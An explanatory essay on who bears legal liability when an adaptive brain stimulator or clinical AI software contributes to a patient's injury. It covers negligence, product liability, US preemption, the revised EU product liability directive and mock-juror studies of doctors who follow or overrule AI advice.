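- He was already on 3.2. Software proposed lowering it to 2.6, and his clinician rejected the proposal.
- The stimulator adjusts itself, and it raised the current to 3.2, the upper limit his clinician had set.
- The stimulator adjusts itself, and it delivered 3.2 although his clinician had set an upper limit of 2.6.

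### Negligence and product liability

A claim against the clinician would normally be for negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the United States and Germany both use this framework but decide cases differently. American juries usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

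The court compares what the clinician did with the standard of care, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself prove a breach. The standard used to be whatever doctors customarily did, but in both countries it has moved towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. Causation is also hard to prove in this case, because people with Parkinson's disease often fall whatever current they receive. The patient would have to show that he probably wouldn't have fallen at 2.6 milliamps.

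A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example by giving staff too little training or time.

A claim against the manufacturer is usually for product liability. American law recognises three kinds of defect: faulty manufacture, unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The European Union's main law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Under both directives, the patient has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

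For prescription devices, most American states also apply the learned intermediary doctrine. The manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by giving the physician adequate warnings, because the physician can weigh the risks for each patient. If the manufacturer clearly tells the physician that walking can make an adaptive stimulator raise the current, and she doesn't tell the patient, his claim that the manufacturer failed to warn him would probably not succeed. His complaint would be against the physician. The doctrine doesn't protect a manufacturer whose warning was too vague to act on, or whose device was badly designed.

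A device manufacturer may have to warn the hospital as well as the clinician. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, even if the maker had warned the surgeon.

### The clinician accepted the proposal

A clinician who accepts the software's proposal is an obvious person to sue, but the court must still decide what a competent clinician would have noticed. If her notes record dyskinesia at 2.9 milliamps, accepting a proposed 3.2 milliamps without checking was probably careless. If the software had misread the electrode's position on a scan, and nothing on her screen or in the patient's history suggested a problem, she has a good defence.

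The manufacturer could be liable for the misread scan. In the EU, it couldn't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the clinician made the final decision, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less for a defect when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The patient's own fault can reduce the payment, for instance if he had felt the dyskinesia for days and ignored a clear instruction to turn the current down.

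The hospital's responsibility depends on the clinician's working conditions. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that introduces accurate software, reduces its physicians to checking the output, and gives each of them more patients because checking is quick. Most would probably end up accepting whatever the software proposed. The paper warns that the physicians could then take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

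A reviewer could use the decision log to tell whether the error was visible to the clinician. The useful entries are the software version, the inputs, the device's proposed setting and stated confidence, and the setting the clinician had in mind before she saw the proposal. The time between the proposal and her response would show whether she had time to check anything.

### The clinician rejected a sound proposal

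If the clinician refused the software's proposal to lower the current and the patient then fell, the proposal was right, but that doesn't make her negligent. The court should judge her on what she knew when she refused. If the patient's tremor had returned at 2.6 milliamps in the clinic, she may have been reasonable to risk dyskinesia to control the tremor. If she dismissed the proposal without reading it, she has little defence.

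The manufacturer has a strong defense because following the software's advice would have avoided the extra current. It could still share responsibility if the screen hid the recordings that showed dyskinesia, or if the software had made so many poor proposals that clinicians had good reason to ignore them. The hospital might share responsibility if it knew that staff were dismissing proposals unread and did nothing.

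The patient may have asked to keep the higher current because he hated the tremor. If the clinician explained the risk of falling and he accepted it, that helps her defense. If she never mentioned the risk, he may have a separate claim that he didn't give informed consent.

The most useful log entry is the clinician's reason for overruling the software, recorded at the time. An entry such as "Tremor returned at 2.6" would support her decision, particularly if the log also shows the test. Without a reason, the log shows only that she overruled software that turned out to be right.

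### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with software

Legal scholars had worried that the law would discourage doctors from following AI, because courts tend to favour standard care and software may recommend something else. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether potential jurors also favour standard care. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed.

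The participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher scores suggest a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. These are the average ratings:

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
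|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Every group gave its lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. When the software recommended a non-standard dose, refusing it and giving standard care did not clearly protect the doctor. Participants in 2020 rated accepting that advice slightly higher than refusing it, but the difference was not significant in the later samples.

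Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three of their groups considered both whether the care was standard and whether the software had recommended it. The evidence is weaker for the 248 physicians. They rated doctors higher for accepting the software's advice, but whether the care was standard made no statistically clear difference to their ratings.

In both experiments, the treatment always harmed the patient. A doctor who had rejected the software's advice therefore looked wrong in hindsight, while one who had accepted it could at least say that the software had recommended the treatment. The participants also heard no expert witnesses. The results apply only loosely to brain stimulation, where there may be no standard current to compare 3.2 milliamps with.

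Experiments on missed diagnoses show a similar penalty for disagreeing with software. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which more than 1,300 people considered a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the story didn't mention AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient, compared with half when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

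Among participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient against the radiologist if they weren't told how often the AI's negative results were wrong, and a third did if they were. A court that hears about the rejected stimulator proposal should likewise be told how often the software's proposals were poor.

Recording an independent judgement may protect clinicians too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 participants. In the experiment's scenario, the AI correctly flagged a bleed on a scan, but the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when he read it both before and after. The missed bleed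 and the harm were the same in both versions, so participants seem to have given him credit for the extra care.

Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says the risk of blame pushes radiologists to agree with AI, and patients then pay for unnecessary tests. In treatment, the same pressure could lead a clinician to accept a current she thinks is too high. In Medical Economics (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that for now the safest way to use AI is to confirm a judgement, not to replace it. She also thinks jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

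### The device stayed within the clinician's limits

Suppose the upper limit was 3.2 milliamps, and when the patient got up to make breakfast, the false signal from his walking drove the current up to that limit. The clinician made the relevant decision months earlier, when she chose the limit. Her choice would be hard to defend if she had tested 3.2 milliamps while his medication was working and seen dyskinesia, but if she had tested it carefully and seen none, she probably met the standard of care.

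The hospital might be at fault if the device's records had shown the current at its upper limit for hours every day and nobody had time to check them. The manufacturer's liability would depend on whether it had warned clinicians about walking and whether a reasonable design would have filtered out the movement. The patient's responsibility would depend on whether someone had taught him to switch to constant stimulation when dyskinesia started, and whether he could do so in time.

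A patient may be harmed even though everyone acted reasonably. If the clinician tested the limit, the manufacturer gave a clear warning, and no safer design was available, the patient would get no compensation under negligence law. The patient might get none under product liability law either, since a device with a known and disclosed risk is not necessarily defective.

To settle the facts, the log would need to show the limits in force, who set them and when, what signal triggered the increase, and when anyone last reviewed the data. Some implants keep detailed records for only a day or two, so someone should download them soon after the fall.

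### The device exceeded the limits

If the clinician set a limit of 2.6 milliamps and the stimulator delivered 3.2, the manufacturer bears the most responsibility, because people are entitled to expect a device to stay within its limits. The clinician would be at fault if she had typed the wrong limit, or had seen the device exceed it before and done nothing. The hospital would be at fault if it had ignored a recall notice. The patient might lose part of his compensation if he had ignored an alarm that meant he should switch the device off.

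The log can show which limit was in force and whether a software update had changed it. The current the device delivered is harder to establish. If the log stores the current that the software set, it will show 2.6 even when a faulty circuit delivers 3.2, and an engineer would have to test the device to measure its actual output.

### American claims over approved devices

In the United States, the patient might have no claim against the manufacturer even if the design was poor. Deep brain stimulators reach the market through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims that a device approved this way should have had a different design or warning. The case concerned a balloon catheter that burst after a doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of 8.

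Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke a federal requirement, for example by selling a unit that didn't match the approved design. The patient whose stimulator exceeded its limit might therefore have a claim. The patient whose stimulator worked as approved, within the clinician's limits, could probably sue only the clinician and the hospital.

This rule has already defeated claims involving implanted defibrillators, which detect dangerous heart rhythms and deliver shocks without anyone's approval. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect the defibrillator to the heart, could fracture and produce false signals, which could trigger needless shocks. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims, although Medtronic agreed to settle the same year.

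Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an earlier product have less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker to go ahead. Insulin advice software might therefore be easier to sue over than a stimulator, but American courts haven't settled whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

Courts have so far issued few decisions about software that chooses treatment. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and Tacconelli and colleagues give the shortage of real cases as a reason for studying hypothetical ones.

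### What the revised EU directive changes

Under the European Union's directive, software is a product, so the maker of a program that only proposes stimulator settings can be liable in the same way as the maker of the stimulator. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they can still update. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect was caused by an update under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update had removed the patient's limit of 2.6 milliamps, the manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by showing that the stimulator had no defect when he received it.

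The rules on evidence may matter more to the patient, because the manufacturer holds most of the technical information. If his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the control rule and the stored signals. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider trade secrets, and it can require that the evidence be easy to understand. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the patient, which might include records from his phone.

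The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.

A stimulator may well have an obvious malfunction if it exceeds its limit, but not if it follows its rule within the limits. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both without an obvious malfunction, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

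The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Some rechargeable stimulators are meant to last about 15 years, so a patient could fall after the right to compensation had expired.

The directive doesn't cover clinicians and hospitals that only use a device. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address gaps in ordinary liability law but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims against clinicians therefore still depend on national law. A hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it develops dosing software for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's.

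#### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved it back a day, so a product first supplied on 9 December is covered. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later update or substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

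Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the new EU Product Liability Directive, and many were late. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. It did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

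National laws also differ. German courts can order third parties, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, and this could presumably extend to a hospital that holds the decision log. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult it must be to prove a claim, which helps patients.

The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, except in Northern Ireland, which must adopt it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software as a product in UK law.

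### Responsibility without control

Marks and colleagues hold that automation reduces how often clinicians act but not their responsibility. After setting up the device, the clinician still has to respond to alerts, meet the patient regularly and understand accurately what the device is doing. The international standard for these controllers makes the designer responsible for a display that helps the clinician understand this.

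Critics reply that responsibility without control is unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the problem a "moral crumple zone". In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane in a situation they misunderstood. A nurse who suddenly has to take over from an automatic ventilator could be in a similar position.

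Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a clinician who only checks software's recommendation can be legally accountable for a decision whose reasoning she can't fully examine. Some clinicians already expect this. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, the doctor would still be at fault.

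Giorgetti and colleagues go further and call such software a decision-maker alongside the physician because, unlike an X-ray, it turns patient data into a finished recommendation. They think it is unreasonable to hold the physician solely responsible. That seems right, but software can't pay compensation, so the manufacturer, the hospital or an insurer has to pay its share.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Marks and colleagues mainly describe clinical duties, while the critics mainly describe blame after an injury. The clinician in the stimulator case chose the limit of 3.2 milliamps and should answer for that choice. She couldn't see the false signal that morning or redesign the filter that let it through, so she shouldn't answer for either. But her duty to monitor is fair only if the hospital gives her time for it and the device shows her what she needs.

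### Ways to share responsibility

A 2022 article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* proposed a model based on the supervision of nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. They practise independently in some American states and under a physician's supervision in others. The supervising physician agrees on what the nurse may do, reviews a sample of cases and is available for difficult ones, but typically doesn't approve every prescription.

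This suits the stimulator that stayed within its limits. The clinician would be responsible for choosing a suitable patient, setting sensible limits and reviewing the records as agreed, but not for each change of current. The comparison fails when the device itself makes the mistake. A nurse practitioner has a licence and usually insurance, can be sued, and can recognise a case beyond her competence. None of this is true of a stimulator, so the manufacturer would have to take over the nurse's share of the liability. Supervision also takes time, so a physician responsible for 200 stimulators could still become a liability sink.

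Manufacturers could agree to take more of the liability. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and carry insurance. This policy works well for the stimulator that exceeded its limit. It is harder to apply when a device follows its rule within limits the clinician chose, because the manufacturer would reasonably want some control over those limits before insuring the result.

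Courts can also divide the cost. Suppose a patient loses €100,000, and a court holds the manufacturer 60 per cent responsible, the hospital 30 per cent and the clinician 10 per cent. If each is liable to the patient for the whole amount, he can collect €100,000 from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover €40,000 from the other two. He doesn't have to bring three claims or bear the loss if one of the three can't pay. But dividing responsibility protects the clinician only if the court does it fairly, and a log that records little besides her approval will make her share look larger.

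None of these arrangements helps a patient who is injured even though everyone acted reasonably, but a no-fault scheme would. New Zealand, for example, compensates many treatment injuries without determining who was to blame. Such a scheme would still have to investigate injuries, because otherwise manufacturers and hospitals would learn little from them.

### When the patient supervises the device at home

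The man with the stimulator was alone in his kitchen, so only he could have stopped the treatment. Whether he should bear part of the loss depends on what he could realistically have done. The EU directive requires courts to consider the needs of the people for whom a product is intended. People with Parkinson's disease may have tremor or move slowly, so a stop control that requires three precise taps on a phone could be a defect. He would hardly be at fault for failing to use it in the few seconds before a fall.

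The learned intermediary doctrine also fits home devices less well, because a warning to the physician may not reach the person who has to act on it. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, manufacturers should warn patients directly when they have reason to know that clinicians won't be in a position to reduce the risk. One example is an overnight fault in an insulin pump.

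Family members often supervise too. If a parent sleeps through an alarm on a child's defective insulin pump, the directive appears to treat the parent as a third party, so the manufacturer would still owe the child full compensation. The manufacturer might try to recover some of the money from the parent, depending on national law.

Some people with diabetes build their own automatic systems by connecting a pump and a glucose sensor with free software that volunteers write. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. These patients could still claim for a defect in the pump, but they may have nobody to claim against if the volunteers' software calculates the wrong dose.

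A clinician who sends a device home should choose a patient who can manage it, teach the patient when to stop it, and explain how soon someone will read its alerts. If a stimulator sends an alert on Friday night and the clinic won't read it until Monday, a patient who believes someone is watching may wait for a call when they can phone for help or switch to constant stimulation.
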